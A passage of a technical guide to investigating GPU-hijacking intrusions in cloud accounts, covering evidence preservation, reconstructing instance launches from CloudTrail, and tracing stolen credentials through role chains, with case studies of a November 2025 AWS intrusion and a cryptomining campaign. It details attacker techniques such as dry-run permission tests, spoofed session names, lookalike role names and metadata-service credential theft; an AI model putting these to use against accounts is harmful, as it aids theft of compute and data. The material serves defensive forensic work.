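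With managed containers and managed training services, the provider runs the servers, starting machines for each job the customer submits and removing them when the job ends. The customer usually has no disk to snapshot and no way to capture memory, but can save the job's definition, the identity that submitted it, its printed output, and whatever it wrote to a bucket. On SageMaker, AWS's training service, checkpoints are saved to a bucket only if the job's definition specifies it or the job's code uploads them. Some telemetry is also available if the customer enabled it beforehand. AWS's *Amazon ECS Managed Instances now supports NVIDIA GPU metrics* (2026) announced per-GPU metrics on one managed container service for customers who turn on its enhanced monitoring.

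Some smaller GPU providers rent whole servers, others rent only containers, and some are marketplaces for hardware owned by third parties. A customer may find no snapshots and no log of control-plane actions beyond a billing page. This is a practical concern because the second Fireworks intrusion came through an outside provider that hosted its research machines. The customer should immediately save the billing page, the login history and every notification email, then contact the provider.

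The provider's records may include host logs, network measurements, the addresses used to log in, payment details, and notes of what its staff did. The provider deletes these on a schedule that it may not publish. A preservation request asks it to suspend that deletion. The request should give the account number, the identifiers of the instances and disks, the Regions, and a time range in UTC. It should also name the kinds of record wanted, because the provider may interpret "all logs" narrowly. Finally, it should ask for written confirmation and the date the hold will end.

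A provider that refuses to disclose another customer's data may still agree to preserve it. If it won't, the police may be able to compel it to do so. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act requires a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days when a government body asks, and for another 90 if that body renews the request. A private company cannot invoke this power, which is a reason to report the crime early.

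Preservation depends heavily on the provider's competence and goodwill. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected 62 difficulties of cloud forensics in its report IR 8006, and *NIST Cloud Computing Forensic Reference Architecture* (Herman, Iorga and colleagues, 2024) summarises them. They include doubts about whether providers can be trusted as first responders, record-keeping staff who know little about evidence, and contracts that lack the necessary terms. Missing contract terms are the easiest of these to fix, but only before an incident. A customer can negotiate retention periods and a named contact when it signs.

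### Keeping the copies trustworthy

The standards give less practical help than their titles suggest. NIST says the immediate goal of IR 8006 is to begin a dialogue. The reference architecture by Herman and colleagues (SP 800-201) pairs each of the 62 difficulties with each of 347 functions of a cloud system, to assess whether removing the difficulty would make that function easier to investigate. With more than 21,000 pairs, it is a tool for designing a system and is of little use during an intrusion.

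ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard from 2012, is closer to a working guide to handling evidence. It distinguishes collection, which means taking the device, from acquisition, which means copying the data and is normally all that a cloud customer can do. Under the standard, investigators should be able to justify each choice and, where possible, repeat the procedure and get the same result. They cannot repeat a memory capture on a running machine, so they have to rely more on notes made at the time.

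The basic safeguard is a hash, a short value that a function such as SHA-256 computes from a file and that changes if any bit of the file changes. Responders should hash each item as soon as they have it and again whenever it moves. A matching hash shows that the copy has not changed since the first hash, but an intruder may have altered the original before then. For logs, Herman and colleagues suggest digitally signed digests, which let an investigator detect later tampering. CloudTrail can produce these digests for a trail if the customer has switched them on.

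In the cloud, an examiner creates a new disk from the snapshot and attaches it to an analysis machine, relying on software settings to block writing instead of the hardware device used in a laboratory. Some Linux file systems finish interrupted writes when a machine mounts the disk, even in read-only mode, unless the examiner turns that off. It is safer to leave the snapshot alone and work on a disposable copy. A retention lock can stop anyone, including the account's administrator, from deleting or overwriting files in a bucket before a set date.

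This evidence should be kept in a separate forensic account that has its own administrators and does not trust the compromised account. Otherwise, an intruder with administrator rights could delete it. AWS doesn't let customers share a snapshot with another account if it is encrypted under AWS's default key, so responders must first make a copy under a key of their own. This can delay the transfer, and it helps to have the key ready. AWS's *Cyber forensics* offers a design for a forensic account as a starting point to be developed with legal advisers, and does not claim that it suits criminal investigations. AWS also does not intend the output of its automated capture scripts to count as electronic evidence, so a company that expects to go to court should not assume that using AWS's tools is enough to meet the rules on admissibility.

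The chain of custody records who collected each item, when and how, and who has handled it since. Automation helps because a script can log its steps more reliably than a tired engineer. CloudTrail also records many of the responders' actions, in the same log as the intruder's. If responders share an administrator login that the intruder had also used, it may later be hard to tell whether a responder or the intruder deleted a disk, so each responder should use a named role created for the case.

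## How is the life of an instance reconstructed from launch to deletion?

Once the logs are safe, investigators can work out what happened to each instance, including any deleted before the investigation began. On AWS they mostly follow the instance ID, which starts with "i-" and which AWS assigns at launch. The ID appears in the launch record, in records of later changes and in the termination request. The intruder's preparations predate the ID, so investigators have to find them by searching for the principal that launched the instance, or for the names the intruder gave to a key or firewall rule.

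The table gives the CloudTrail events for a machine that someone launches directly.

| Stage | CloudTrail event | Useful fields |
|---|---|---|
| Quota check | GetServiceQuota, RequestServiceQuotaIncrease | Quota code, value requested |
| Permission test | RunInstances, as a dry run | Instance type, error code |
| Image search | DescribeImages | Name filter, image owner |
| Login key | CreateKeyPair, ImportKeyPair | Key name, fingerprint |
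| Firewall rule | CreateSecurityGroup, AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress | Ports, permitted addresses |
| Launch | RunInstances | Instance type, count, image, key name, attached role, instance ID, error code |
| Extra disks | CreateVolume, AttachVolume | Size, source snapshot, volume ID |
| Later changes | ModifyInstanceAttribute, StopInstances, StartInstances | Attribute changed, new value |
| Termination | TerminateInstances | Instance ID, previous state |

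Google Cloud logs a launch under a method name ending in "compute.instances.insert". It normally writes one entry when the operation starts and another when it finishes, so counting entries can give twice the true number of machines. Azure logs a launch as "Microsoft.Compute/virtualMachines/write" but uses the same name for changes to an existing machine, so the investigator has to check whether the machine already existed.

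### Preparations

AWS limits how much GPU capacity each account may use, and an intruder who wants a large machine may check the limit first. GPU families have their own quotas, so investigators can tell from the quota code in the intruder's request whether it was about GPUs or ordinary servers.

A dry run is a launch request with a flag that makes AWS check permissions without starting an instance. AWS returns the error code DryRunOperation if the caller has the required permissions and UnauthorizedOperation if not. A successful test therefore appears in the log as an error, and an investigator who filters out errors will miss it.

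The intruder's search for machine images can indicate what kind of work they planned, because AWS and others publish images with deep-learning software already installed. CloudTrail records the search terms but not the results. An investigator has to repeat the search to learn how many images the intruder saw, and the results may have changed since.

The login key and firewall rule show how the intruder meant to reach the machine. CreateKeyPair makes a new key, while ImportKeyPair uploads the public half of a key the intruder already had, which might match one found on another compromised server. Opening port 22 in the firewall suggests remote login, and opening port 8888 suggests a Jupyter notebook, a web page from which a user can run code, though many legitimate engineers open both ports too.

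### Successful and failed launches

AWS advises investigators to open a machine's RunInstances event to identify who launched it. The response part of the record lists the instance ID, private address and network interface, which investigators can look up in flow logs.

A failed launch produces no instance ID and no charge, so anyone working from the bill will overlook it. Its record still contains the instance type, the number of machines, the image and the key name. A request for an eight-GPU server is therefore good evidence that someone intended to get one, even if AWS had none available. It is weaker evidence of what they intended to use it for, because cryptocurrency miners also want GPUs.

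*AWS's How do I troubleshoot InsufficientInstanceCapacity errors* explains that a launch fails with this error when AWS does not have enough machines available. The account's permissions did not block the launch, and the same request might have worked an hour later. An intruder who gets this error often tries another instance type or another Region, so the next few minutes of the log are worth checking closely.

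Several failures can come from a single command, because AWS's command-line tool and programming libraries automatically repeat some failed requests. The sample error message on the same AWS page mentions four retries, which would make five requests in total. Repeats a second or two apart with the same client token (an identifier that marks requests as copies of each other) were probably automatic retries rather than new decisions by the user.

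### Searching every Region

The search for launches has to include Regions the customer never uses. AWS's *Unused/Unsupported Cloud Regions* notes that an intruder may need to enable a Region first, so an unexplained EnableRegion event is a warning sign. MITRE's *Unused/Unsupported Cloud Regions* (2019), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, adds that an intruder may choose a Region where the more advanced detection services do not operate. The monthly bill lists charges by Region, which helps investigators quickly decide where to look first, but it will not show a Region where every launch failed.

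The search terms need to be broad. The launch events listed in AWS's *Modify Cloud Compute Infrastructure* include RunInstances, RequestSpotFleet and several events for creating or changing container clusters. Investigators should also search for StartInstances, because an intruder can take over a stopped GPU machine instead of launching a new one, and ModifyInstanceAttribute, which can turn a stopped ordinary server into a GPU server by changing its type. For logs stored in a database, AWS gives a sample query for all event names ending in "Instances". It returns launches, starts, stops and terminations, along with many harmless requests to list machines.

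### Disks and start-up scripts

The disks an instance starts with are hard to trace. According to AWS's *Why can't I search CloudTrail event logs to find the username*, CloudTrail has no CreateVolume event for a disk created during a launch, so investigators have to use the RunInstances event instead. But in *How do you find the EBS Volume IDS for a Volume*, a user on AWS's support forum reported that the RunInstances event did not contain the disk's ID, which first appeared when someone took a snapshot of the disk, detached it or deleted it.

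While the instance exists, the control plane can list its disks. After the instance is deleted, investigators may have to work backwards from a snapshot, which keeps the ID of its source disk. AWS's *Amazon EventBridge events for Amazon EBS* describes a notice sent within five minutes after a disk created from a snapshot finishes initialising. Investigators can use these notices only if the customer had arranged to store them.

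The start-up script, which AWS calls user data, contains commands that the instance runs when it first boots. On a training machine, it might install the software, fetch the data and start the job, so it can be the most informative document in the case. CloudTrail replaces the script's contents with a note that it removed sensitive data, so an investigator can tell from the log that a launch included a script, but not what the script did.

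Investigators can retrieve the startup script from the control plane while the instance exists, even if it is stopped. Linux images usually also leave a copy on the root disk, with a log of the commands' output. If the launch used a template, the template holds its own copy, which can remain after the instance is deleted. If investigators find a script anywhere else, such as in a storage bucket, they need to match it to a particular launch before they can say that it ran.

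### Instances that no longer exist

Investigators can find deleted instances by collecting every instance ID from the launch records and removing those that still exist. Each remaining ID should have an ending, but not always a TerminateInstances event. AWS logs a BidEvictedEvent when it reclaims a spot instance. A shutdown from inside the operating system can also terminate an instance without a termination request.

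If the launch is older than the surviving logs, other records may still contain the instance ID. CloudWatch metrics include it, and so do detailed billing reports if the customer chose to add resource IDs. When a program on an instance uses the role attached to that instance, AWS normally names the role session after the instance ID, so the program's requests can reveal it. If there is no termination record, the last metric, network connection or billed hour gives the earliest time the instance could have been terminated.

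### When a service makes the launch

Cloud services launch many GPU machines to fulfil a person's request for something else, such as a group of servers or a finished training job. The investigator then has to trace the launch back to that request, and how to do so depends on the service.

CloudFormation normally acts with the caller's own permissions, so the launch record contains both the caller's principal and the service's name. In the mining scenario from AWS's guide, the first clue was a rise in the bill. Responders then found a set of resources named CRYPTO that nobody recognised. The creation record showed that the intruder had signed in to the web console without a second authentication factor, then run a script in CloudShell, the console's built-in command line.

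The request specified the company's network and subnets, and AWS concludes from this that the intruder had explored the account beforehand. But a script could have looked up those details in the 50-second gap before the request, so investigators would need to find the earlier lookups before relying on AWS's conclusion. The role in the record, WSParticipantRole, looks like one from a training workshop, so the scenario may be an exercise.

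The template in such a case is itself evidence, because it specifies the instance types, firewall rules, start-up scripts and any new roles. If the intruder stored it in a bucket, AWS notes that the upload event shows when they first staged their tools. CloudFormation keeps the template for 90 days after the set of resources is deleted.

Instances launched by Auto Scaling are harder to trace to a person because the service acts under its own role. An auto scaling group is a set of instances that AWS keeps at a chosen size by launching and terminating machines as needed. The launch record lists the service's role as the principal, usually AWSServiceRoleForAutoScaling, according to AWS's *Service-linked roles for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling*. The person appears only in the earlier request to create or enlarge the group. According to AWS, CloudTrail records the caller, IP address and time of that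 request. Auto Scaling tags each instance with the group's name, which links the launch record to the request.

The group's settings usually come from a launch template, a saved list of launch options that can include a start-up script. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling API permissions*, anyone who creates a group from a launch template also needs permission to launch instances, but someone without that permission may still be able to enlarge an existing group. An intruder could also add a new version to the template used by a group that already runs GPUs. The next machines would then launch under the service's role with the intruder's script, so investigators should compare the template's versions as well as look for new groups.

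Auto Scaling keeps an activity history that gives a reason for each change. In one AWS example, the reason is a scheduled action that changed a group's size. Whoever set the schedule, perhaps weeks earlier, is responsible for such a change. The history's phrase "in response to a user request" can be misleading, because the request often comes from another AWS service or an outside management tool. The corresponding CloudTrail event identifies the software that sent the request.

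With a managed training service, the customer's log may contain no instance launch. SageMaker runs its training machines in accounts that AWS controls, so investigators should search for the CreateTrainingJob event instead. It gives the instance type and count, the container image, the role the job uses and the locations of its input and output. SageMaker's description of the job adds the start time, end time and billable seconds, so investigators do not need a termination event. Some training jobs are created by a tuning job, which trains many versions of a model to find the best settings. Investigators can trace these to a person through the request to create the tuning job.

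Kubernetes, software that runs containers across a cluster of servers, adds another layer between the user and the instance launch. If a user submits a job that needs eight GPUs and no server in the cluster has them free, an autoscaling program requests another machine from the cloud. CloudTrail attributes the launch to that program's role or to Auto Scaling. The user's request is in the Kubernetes audit log, which records requests to the cluster and who made them. That log may attribute the container to a Kubernetes component called the job controller, so the investigator then has to find who created the job.

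Google's managed Kubernetes service records changes in its audit logs by default. Customers of AWS's and Azure's managed Kubernetes services have to turn audit logging on, and without it investigators may be able to trace a launch only as far as the autoscaler. If the intruder used GPUs that were already idle in the cluster, there was no launch to trace. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* describes a similar problem in ECS, AWS's container service, where an intruder can take over an existing container as well as create new ones.

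### The intrusion of 28 November 2025

*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) is the most detailed public account of an intruder launching a GPU machine that may have been meant for training. Brucato and Clark, who work for Sysdig, reconstructed the attack on an AWS customer from CloudTrail.

The intruder found a user's access keys in public S3 buckets that held data for AI models. The user could read much of the account and change the code of programs in Lambda, a service that runs short programs on demand. One of these programs ran with an administrator's permissions. The intruder replaced its code three times, at first targeting a user who turned out not to be an administrator, until the program created a new access key for an administrator. This happened eight minutes after the theft of the first key. Three minutes later the intruder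 created a user called backdoor-admin.

The start of that eight-minute period is less certain than the later steps, which are management events with exact times. CloudTrail does not log file reads by default, and Brucato and Clark do not explain how they timed the theft.

The GPU launch came after about an hour and 42 minutes, when the intruder had already begun calling hosted models through Bedrock. The intruder searched for Ubuntu images with "Deep Learning" in the name and got more than 1,300 matches. They created a login key called stevan-gpu-key and a firewall rule that let any address connect to any TCP port. They then used backdoor-admin to try five times to launch a p5.48xlarge, the eight-GPU machine described earlier, under the name stevan-gpu-monster. All five attempts failed for lack of capacity. The attempts may have been automatic repeats of one command, so their number alone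 is weak evidence of the intruder's persistence.

The intruder launched a smaller machine that was available, a p4d.24xlarge with eight older A100 GPUs, and terminated it after five minutes. At the list price of $32.77 an hour, those five minutes cost less than three dollars. Brucato and Clark could not explain the termination, and losing access presumably wasn't the reason, because the victim cut off the intruder's access about four minutes after it.

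The evidence for training comes from a script that the intruder left in one of the victim's buckets. It contains code for a Lambda function that would launch a p4d.24xlarge instance with a start-up script. The start-up script installs training software, opens a JupyterLab notebook server on port 8888 and tries to download a checkpoint. It then starts training a model called "transformer-12b", which presumably has 12 billion parameters, on eight GPUs for 100 passes through the data.

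The published details do not establish that this describes what the p4d instance did in its five minutes. The instance type matches, and the open firewall rule would have allowed connections to the notebook. However, the script's login instructions name a key called claude-training-key, while the intruder created one called stevan-gpu-key. The script would also have launched the machine from Lambda, whose role would then appear in the log, but Brucato and Clark attribute the launch to backdoor-admin. The intruder may have used a different version of the start-up script or none at all. Someone could have settled this by reading the instance's user data while the machine existed.

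The published script would probably not have trained anything even if it had run. It tries to fetch the training code from a GitHub repository that does not exist, and continues after the download fails. It then runs train.py, which nothing else in the script supplies. The checkpoint would arrive as a compressed archive that the script never unpacks. The notebook server would still have started, giving the intruder a way into the machine that did not depend on AWS credentials. Brucato and Clark take the nonexistent repository as a sign that a language model wrote the code.

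In their introduction, they write that the intruder launched GPU instances "for model training", but their fuller discussion leaves open whether the purpose was training or reselling access to the machine. The fuller discussion fits the evidence better. The script is good evidence that the intruder was considering a training run, but establishing whether any training took place would require evidence from the machine itself.

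Brucato and Clark describe a log event called SharedSnapshotVolumeCreated in two ways. Their main text mentions it alongside the launch of the instance with a "shared" two-terabyte disk, while their timeline says that the intruder shared the instance's snapshot, which would be more serious. AWS defines the event as someone using a shared snapshot to create a disk. Sharing a snapshot is a separate action, ModifySnapshotAttribute, which gives another account permission to use it.

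AWS lists the event among those that let owners see what others do with their shared snapshots. If the victim owned this snapshot, another account was making a disk from it, and any data it held was leaving the victim's control. But the event may only reflect the instance's launch, because a new instance's root disk comes from the snapshot behind its machine image, which often belongs to the image's publisher. This explanation fits AWS's definition less well but Brucato and Clark's main text better. The snapshot's ID and owner, along with any earlier record of someone creating or sharing it, would show which explanation is right. Brucato and Clark publish none of these, so the event by itself does not show that data left the account.

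### Mining on a larger scale

AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign that began on 2 November 2025 and affected several customers. The intruder used stolen credentials with near-administrator permissions to check account quotas, then sent several launch requests as dry runs. AWS says this avoided costs and made detection less likely. CloudTrail still recorded the dry runs, and AWS recommends an alert for them in accounts that don't normally use them.

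The intruder then created two launch templates and 14 auto scaling groups, each set to start with 20 instances and grow to as many as 999. Together the groups would start with 280 instances and could grow to almost 14,000, far more than an ordinary account's quota. These settings show only what the intruder wanted, so the number of instances that ran has to come from the launch records. After reaching the limits of the groups, the intruder launched more instances directly. The launches would therefore appear under two principals, the Auto Scaling role and the compromised user, and a search for either one alone would miss some of the instances.

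Some of the groups requested GPU and other machine-learning instances at spot prices, and the rest requested ordinary servers. The sample template AWS reproduces specifies a c6a.4xlarge, which has no GPU, but a group can override its template's instance type, so investigators should take the type from the launch record. The intruder also created dozens of ECS clusters, sometimes more than 50 in one attack, and ran miners in containers on servers managed by AWS. Those miners had no RunInstances event in the victim's log.

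Miners were running within ten minutes of the first access. The intruder turned on termination protection for every instance they launched to keep the miners running. The log records this as a ModifyInstanceAttribute event with "disableApiTermination" set to true, and the owner has to reverse the setting before terminating the machine. Datadog's *High volume of AWS EC2 instances created with api termination disabled* describes a detection rule that looks for this setting on multiple instances, together with more than ten launches that include start-up scripts. Administrators also use the setting to prevent accidental termination, so it is weak evidence of an intrusion without the burst of launches.

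AWS could say with confidence what this campaign was for because it recovered the container image, which held a mining program and the addresses of the mining pools (services that combine the work of many miners). In the November 28 case, the published records include the launch and a script, but not the program that ran on the machine.

### Putting the events in order

A timeline should use the UTC time when each event occurred, not when its log entry arrived. It also helps to separate the recorded event from the inference drawn from it, since colleagues may later accept one and reject the other. The sample below uses the November 28 intrusion. Times are in hours and minutes from Brucato and Clark's starting point, and the confidence level applies to the inference.

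| Time | Event | Source | Inference | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Intruder obtains a user's access keys | Public S3 buckets | The keys came from these buckets | Medium, as no record of the read is public |
| 0:08 | Intruder changes a Lambda program's code | CloudTrail: UpdateFunctionCode | This gave the intruder an administrator's key | High |
| 0:11 | backdoor-admin receives full permissions | CloudTrail: CreateUser, AttachUserPolicy | The intruder wanted access that would outlast the first key | High |
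| 1:42 | Five p5.48xlarge launches fail | CloudTrail: RunInstances, with capacity errors | The intruder wanted a large GPU machine | High |
| Soon after 1:42 | One p4d.24xlarge starts | CloudTrail: RunInstances | The victim paid for a GPU machine | High |
| About 1:47 | The instance terminates | CloudTrail: TerminateInstances | The intruder ended it deliberately | High, but the reason is unknown |
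| Not published | A training script is in a bucket | The file itself | The intruder was considering a training run | Medium |
| Not published | The same script runs on the p4d.24xlarge | No published record | The victim's GPUs trained a model | Low |
| About 1:42 or later | SharedSnapshotVolumeCreated | CloudTrail service event | Another account copied the victim's data | Low without the snapshot's owner |
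| 1:51 | The intruder loses access | Brucato and Clark's timeline | The intrusion ended | Medium, as other stolen keys could still work |

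## Which identity gave the commands?

A launch record names a principal, but an intruder often reaches that principal through several others. Brucato and Clark counted 19 principals in the November 28 intrusion. Investigators trace back from the launch to the credential the intruder started with, then search forward from it for everything else the intruder obtained.

### Reading the identity in a record

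CloudTrail records most of the identity details in a block called userIdentity, which AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* describes field by field. The source address and user agent are elsewhere in the same record.

| Field | Content | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| type | Kind of principal, such as root (the account owner's login), IAM user, assumed role, other account or AWS service | Investigators should trust this field over the name |
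| accessKeyId | Identifier of the key that signed the request | Can be empty |
| Session name, at the end of principalId and arn | Label for the role session | The caller can usually choose any text |
| sessionIssuer | The role or user behind temporary credentials | Names the role, not whoever took it on |
| mfaAuthenticated | Whether a user passed a second authentication factor that AWS checked | Normally "false" for software |
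| sourceIPAddress | Where the request came from | May be a relay, a private address or an AWS service |
| userAgent | The program that sent the request | The caller can change it |
| invokedBy | The AWS service that made the request | Absent when no service did |

The first four letters of an AWS access key ID show whether the key is long-term (AKIA) or temporary (ASIA). According to Red Canary's *Cloud Service Hijacking*, intruders on all three large cloud providers typically prefer long-lived credentials. If a company's engineers all use temporary keys, a GPU launch signed with an AKIA key is worth checking early.

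Names are much less reliable. Wiz's *AWS Console Session Traceability* describes an intruder who steals Alice's key, takes on a developers' role and enters Bob's email address as the session name. The later records show Bob's address and do not mention Alice. AWS has seen intruders create an ordinary user called "root", and a role with the same name as AWS's own support role except for a capital I in place of a lower-case L. Others have created a user called HIDDEN_DUE_TO_SECURITY_REASONS, the text CloudTrail substitutes when someone mistypes a user name at login. An investigator skimming the log could mistake that name for a redaction.

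### Tracing back, then forward

The trace works because a temporary key's ID appears in every request signed with the key and in the response to the request that issued it. AWS leaves the secret part of the key out of the log but keeps the ID.

1. Note the access key ID in the launch record.
2. If the ID starts with ASIA, find the event whose response contains it. This is usually AssumeRole, the request to take on a role, but it may also be GetSessionToken, GetFederationToken or a version of AssumeRole for company logins. If the ID starts with AKIA, look for the CreateAccessKey event that made it.
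3. Read who sent the request found in step 2, and which key signed it. Repeat step 2 with that key.
4. Stop at a credential that existed before the intrusion, or when the log offers no further link.
5. For every credential found, search forward through all the requests it signed. Note any new keys, users, roles, passwords and role sessions, and any change to who may take on a role.
6. Add the new credentials to the list and repeat step 5 until a complete pass finds nothing new.

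An investigator who stops at the first AKIA key may stop too early, because intruders often create their own long-term keys. The search in step 2 is usually short because temporary credentials from these requests last at most 36 hours.

Here is the result for an invented case.

```
AKIA-1: user maria's long-term key
   |
   | 02:10 AssumeRole
   v
ASIA-2: session in role DataReader
   |
   | 02:14 AssumeRole
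   v
ASIA-3: session in role GPUAdmin
   |
   +-- 02:20 RunInstances ------> GPU instance i-0abc
   |                                 |
   |                                 | attached role
   |                                 v
   |                              ASIA-4: the instance's own session
   |
   +-- 02:31 CreateAccessKey ---> AKIA-5: new key for user backup
```

The backward trace runs from the launch through ASIA-3 and ASIA-2 to Maria's key. The forward search finds ASIA-4, which any program on the instance could use, and AKIA-5, which would keep working after the company disabled Maria's key. ASIA-3 would also keep working until it expired, as role credentials normally do.

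The step from ASIA-2 to ASIA-3 is role chaining. *AWS STS Role Chaining*, a detection rule from the security software company Elastic, notes that each such step starts a new session of up to an hour. If two roles can each assume the other, an intruder can alternate between them indefinitely. Doing so for a day would leave a chain of about 24 sessions to trace.

AWS offers a shortcut called source identity, a label that a caller sets when taking on the first role and cannot change later in the chain. In *Keep track of AWS user activity with SourceIdentity attribute*, Griggs set the label once, moved through two roles, and still found it in the record of the final request. The label identifies the caller reliably only if a rule ties its value to that caller. Griggs used "followMe", which identifies nobody. Wiz recommends a policy that refuses access to the role unless the label matches the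 caller's user name. Many Wiz customers had not set this up, and nobody can add the label to old records.

### Where the links break

**Console sessions.** When someone uses a role in the web console, the key ID in the log differs from the one in the AssumeRole response. AWS (2026) mentions that console sessions request new credentials as they run, so one session may involve several keys. Wiz instead matches sessions to AssumeRole events by role name, session name and session creation time, which should fall within about a second of the event. This method can't distinguish two people who assumed the same role under the same session name in the same second, but this should be rare.

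A newer field, signInSessionArn, identifies the sign-in session directly. AWS lists it in the documentation for its European Sovereign Cloud, but its main documentation did not include it in May 2026, so older records may not contain it.

An intruder with stolen keys can also open a console session without a password. According to Elastic's *AWS Sign-In Token Created*, the GetSigninToken request exchanges temporary credentials for a link that opens the console. Elastic's *AWS GetFederationToken Followed by Console Login via Federation Exchange* matches GetFederationToken, GetSigninToken and ConsoleLogin events from the same address within two minutes. The search should cover every Region, because the Region AWS records for a console login depends on the user type and sign-in page.

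**Other accounts.** When a principal in one account assumes a role in another, both accounts log the request, but the records differ. In an example from AWS, the user John appears by name in the log of the caller's account. In the log of the account that owns the role, he is identified only by an account number and an internal identifier, although he also entered his name as the source identity. If the calling account belongs to a stranger, the victim will need help from AWS or a court to trace the caller further. The victim may also miss earlier failed attempts, because AWS does not log refused requests in the role owner's account.

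**Federated logins.** Many companies let staff sign in to AWS through an outside identity provider, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID. CloudTrail then records the token request with the user's name at that provider. Investigators can look in the provider's own logs for further evidence, including the user's source address and whether they passed a second factor. CloudTrail may lack both details. A sample record from AWS gives the source address as "AWS Internal", and Elastic's *AWS Sign-In Console Login with Federated User* warns that CloudTrail can't reliably show whether a federated user passed a second factor.

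AWS changed the user fields in events from IAM Identity Center, its single sign-on service, on 14 July 2025, so queries saved before then may miss people in later events.

When an instance starts with a role attached, the EC2 service (which runs AWS's rented servers) requests the credentials. Bengtson's *Detecting Credential Compromise in AWS* shows that this AssumeRole event has EC2 as its source. The trace therefore ends at a machine, and investigators have to find out who could control it. Lambda programs pose a similar problem. Sophos' *Detecting the use of stolen AWS Lambda credentials* found an AssumeRole event each time Lambda starts a fresh copy of a program, which links the credentials to the program but not to a person. In the November 28 intrusion, the missing link was the request that changed the program's code.

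AWS does not log some unauthenticated token requests that look too malformed to be legitimate. Such requests would rarely produce working credentials, so if the event recording a credential's issue is missing, it is more likely that the investigator overlooked a Region or that the log has expired.

### The web server case

The table lists the four events in the AWS guide's Bedrock case, all on 22 September 2025. In each event, the session name contains the same instance ID and the role is "webdev", which belonged to a web server.

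| Time (UTC) | Request | What the record establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:53:49 | Create a user called "adm1n" | The web server's role session tried this, and AWS refused | How the caller got the credentials |
| 15:59:29 | Sign in to the console | The sign-in succeeded without a second factor | Whether the same person made both requests |
| 17:20:00 | List hosted models, in another Region | The request came from a console session, at the same address as the sign-in | Why the Region changed |
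| 17:25:48 | Send a prompt to Amazon's Nova Pro model | The model took in 944 tokens (pieces of text) and produced 126 | What the prompt and answer contained |

AWS concludes that the intruder exploited server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets outsiders make a web application send requests they choose. The intruder would have made the application query the metadata service, a local service that gives programs on an instance their role's credentials. The older version of this service returns the credentials in response to a simple request, but the newer version first requires a token that a basic forgery cannot obtain.

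The evidence for this is the ec2RoleDelivery field, which is 1.0 in the first record. That value shows that the older metadata service delivered the credentials, but not that anyone exploited the web application. Legitimate software on that server would get the same value, and so would an intruder who had logged in to the server and requested the credentials directly. To confirm that someone did exploit the application, investigators would look in its own logs for a request to the metadata service shortly before 15:53:49.

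The console login is better evidence of theft, since servers don't normally log in to web consoles. Elastic's *AWS EC2 Instance Console Login via Assumed Role* describes such a login as highly anomalous, and lists security tests and automated incident response as the main innocent explanations. The lack of a second factor adds little evidence, because a server wouldn't have one.

AWS says the same address and ec2RoleDelivery value link the events. In the extracts it prints, however, the address appears only in the second and third records, and ec2RoleDelivery only in the first. AWS also says the repeated role confirms that the intruder reused one set of credentials. But an instance's credentials change every one to six hours, according to Bengtson, and the session name stays the same, so the same role could appear with different sets of credentials. The key IDs would help settle whether the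 credentials were reused, at least for requests made outside the console, but the extracts omit them.

AWS considers the change of Region almost certainly deliberate, but the console may have opened in us-east-2 by default, since AWS has used it as the default Region for newer accounts. AWS also identifies the browser as Chrome, although the user agent ends with the marker for Microsoft Edge. This mistake doesn't affect the account of the attack, but it could lead an examiner to search the wrong browsing history on a suspect's laptop.

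### Why not group requests by address?

An intruder can send each request through a different relay, so an investigator who groups requests by source address may mistake one session for dozens of unrelated visitors. The investigator can also easily mistake several people for one, because a whole office may share an address.

Addresses can change for innocent reasons too. Bengtson points out that a request through a private connection to an AWS service shows the machine's private address. He also notes that a machine can gain new addresses while it runs. When a service acts on a user's behalf, the service's name may appear instead of an address.

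It is better to group requests by access key first, then join keys that belong to the same role session, and finally join sessions that trace back to the same first credential. Investigators can then search for other keys used from any IP address that appears with a stolen key, even once, which may reveal a stolen credential that this grouping missed. The user agent can also help link keys, but it is too easy to fake to be enough on its own.

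An investigator with the complete log can test an instance's credentials more directly by comparing every address that used them with those the instance had. Bengtson's method is similar, recording the first address that uses a role session and raising an alarm when a different one appears. A mismatch that none of the innocent reasons explains is strong evidence that the credentials left the machine. A match does not rule out misuse, because an intruder can also send AWS requests through the flawed web application, and these would come from the server's own address. An intruder may also use the credentials from a machine in another AWS account, which AWS says its GuardDuty detection service can flag.

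### Google Cloud and Azure

On Google Cloud, software usually acts as a service account, an identity with its own email address. The audit log records the caller's address in the principalEmail field. If someone uses one service account to act as another, Google normally lists the sequence of identities in a single record, under serviceAccountDelegationInfo. If the caller used a long-term key, the serviceAccountKeyName field identifies it.

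Google records token requests in its Data Access logs, which are off by default. Its records also lack an equivalent of the instance ID in an AWS session name. If ten machines share a service account, the log shows the same email address for all ten, and the source IP address may be the only way to tell them apart.

Azure's counterpart is the managed identity, for which Azure creates and renews the credentials. A system-assigned identity belongs to one machine, so its name in the log identifies the machine, but several machines can share a user-assigned identity. The Activity Log records the caller and details from its token, including an object ID that investigators can look up in Microsoft Entra ID. Entra records managed identities' sign-ins separately from people's and keeps both for at most 30 days unless the customer exports them.

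On Azure, the forward search has to cover both the Activity Log and Entra's audit log. The Activity Log records new permissions on Azure resources, but a new password for an application appears only in Entra's audit log. On Google Cloud, the Admin Activity log records both new service-account keys and permission changes.

### When the suspect owns the credentials

In an insider case, a complete trace may end at an engineer's own login. This proves which account was used, but not that the engineer was at the keyboard. A colleague may have used her unlocked laptop, or malware on it may have copied her session.

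Investigators need records from systems that the cloud credentials don't control. The single sign-on log shows when the account holder signed in, from which device and with which second factor. The device's security log may show whether it was awake and unlocked, and which program contacted AWS. If the sign-in came from her laptop but the launch came from a server abroad, a stolen session becomes more likely. If her laptop's command history contains the launch command and the device log shows that she unlocked it minutes earlier, a stolen session becomes hard to believe, though malware could still have typed the command.

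On a shared cluster, the cloud log may not name the user, but the job scheduler, the software that queues work and assigns it to GPUs, normally records which user name submitted each job and when. This helps investigators find the right account, but it doesn't independently prove who was using it, because the user name may come from the same company login used for cloud access. Tickets can show what the account holder was supposed to be working on, though a missing ticket means little if the team rarely writes them.

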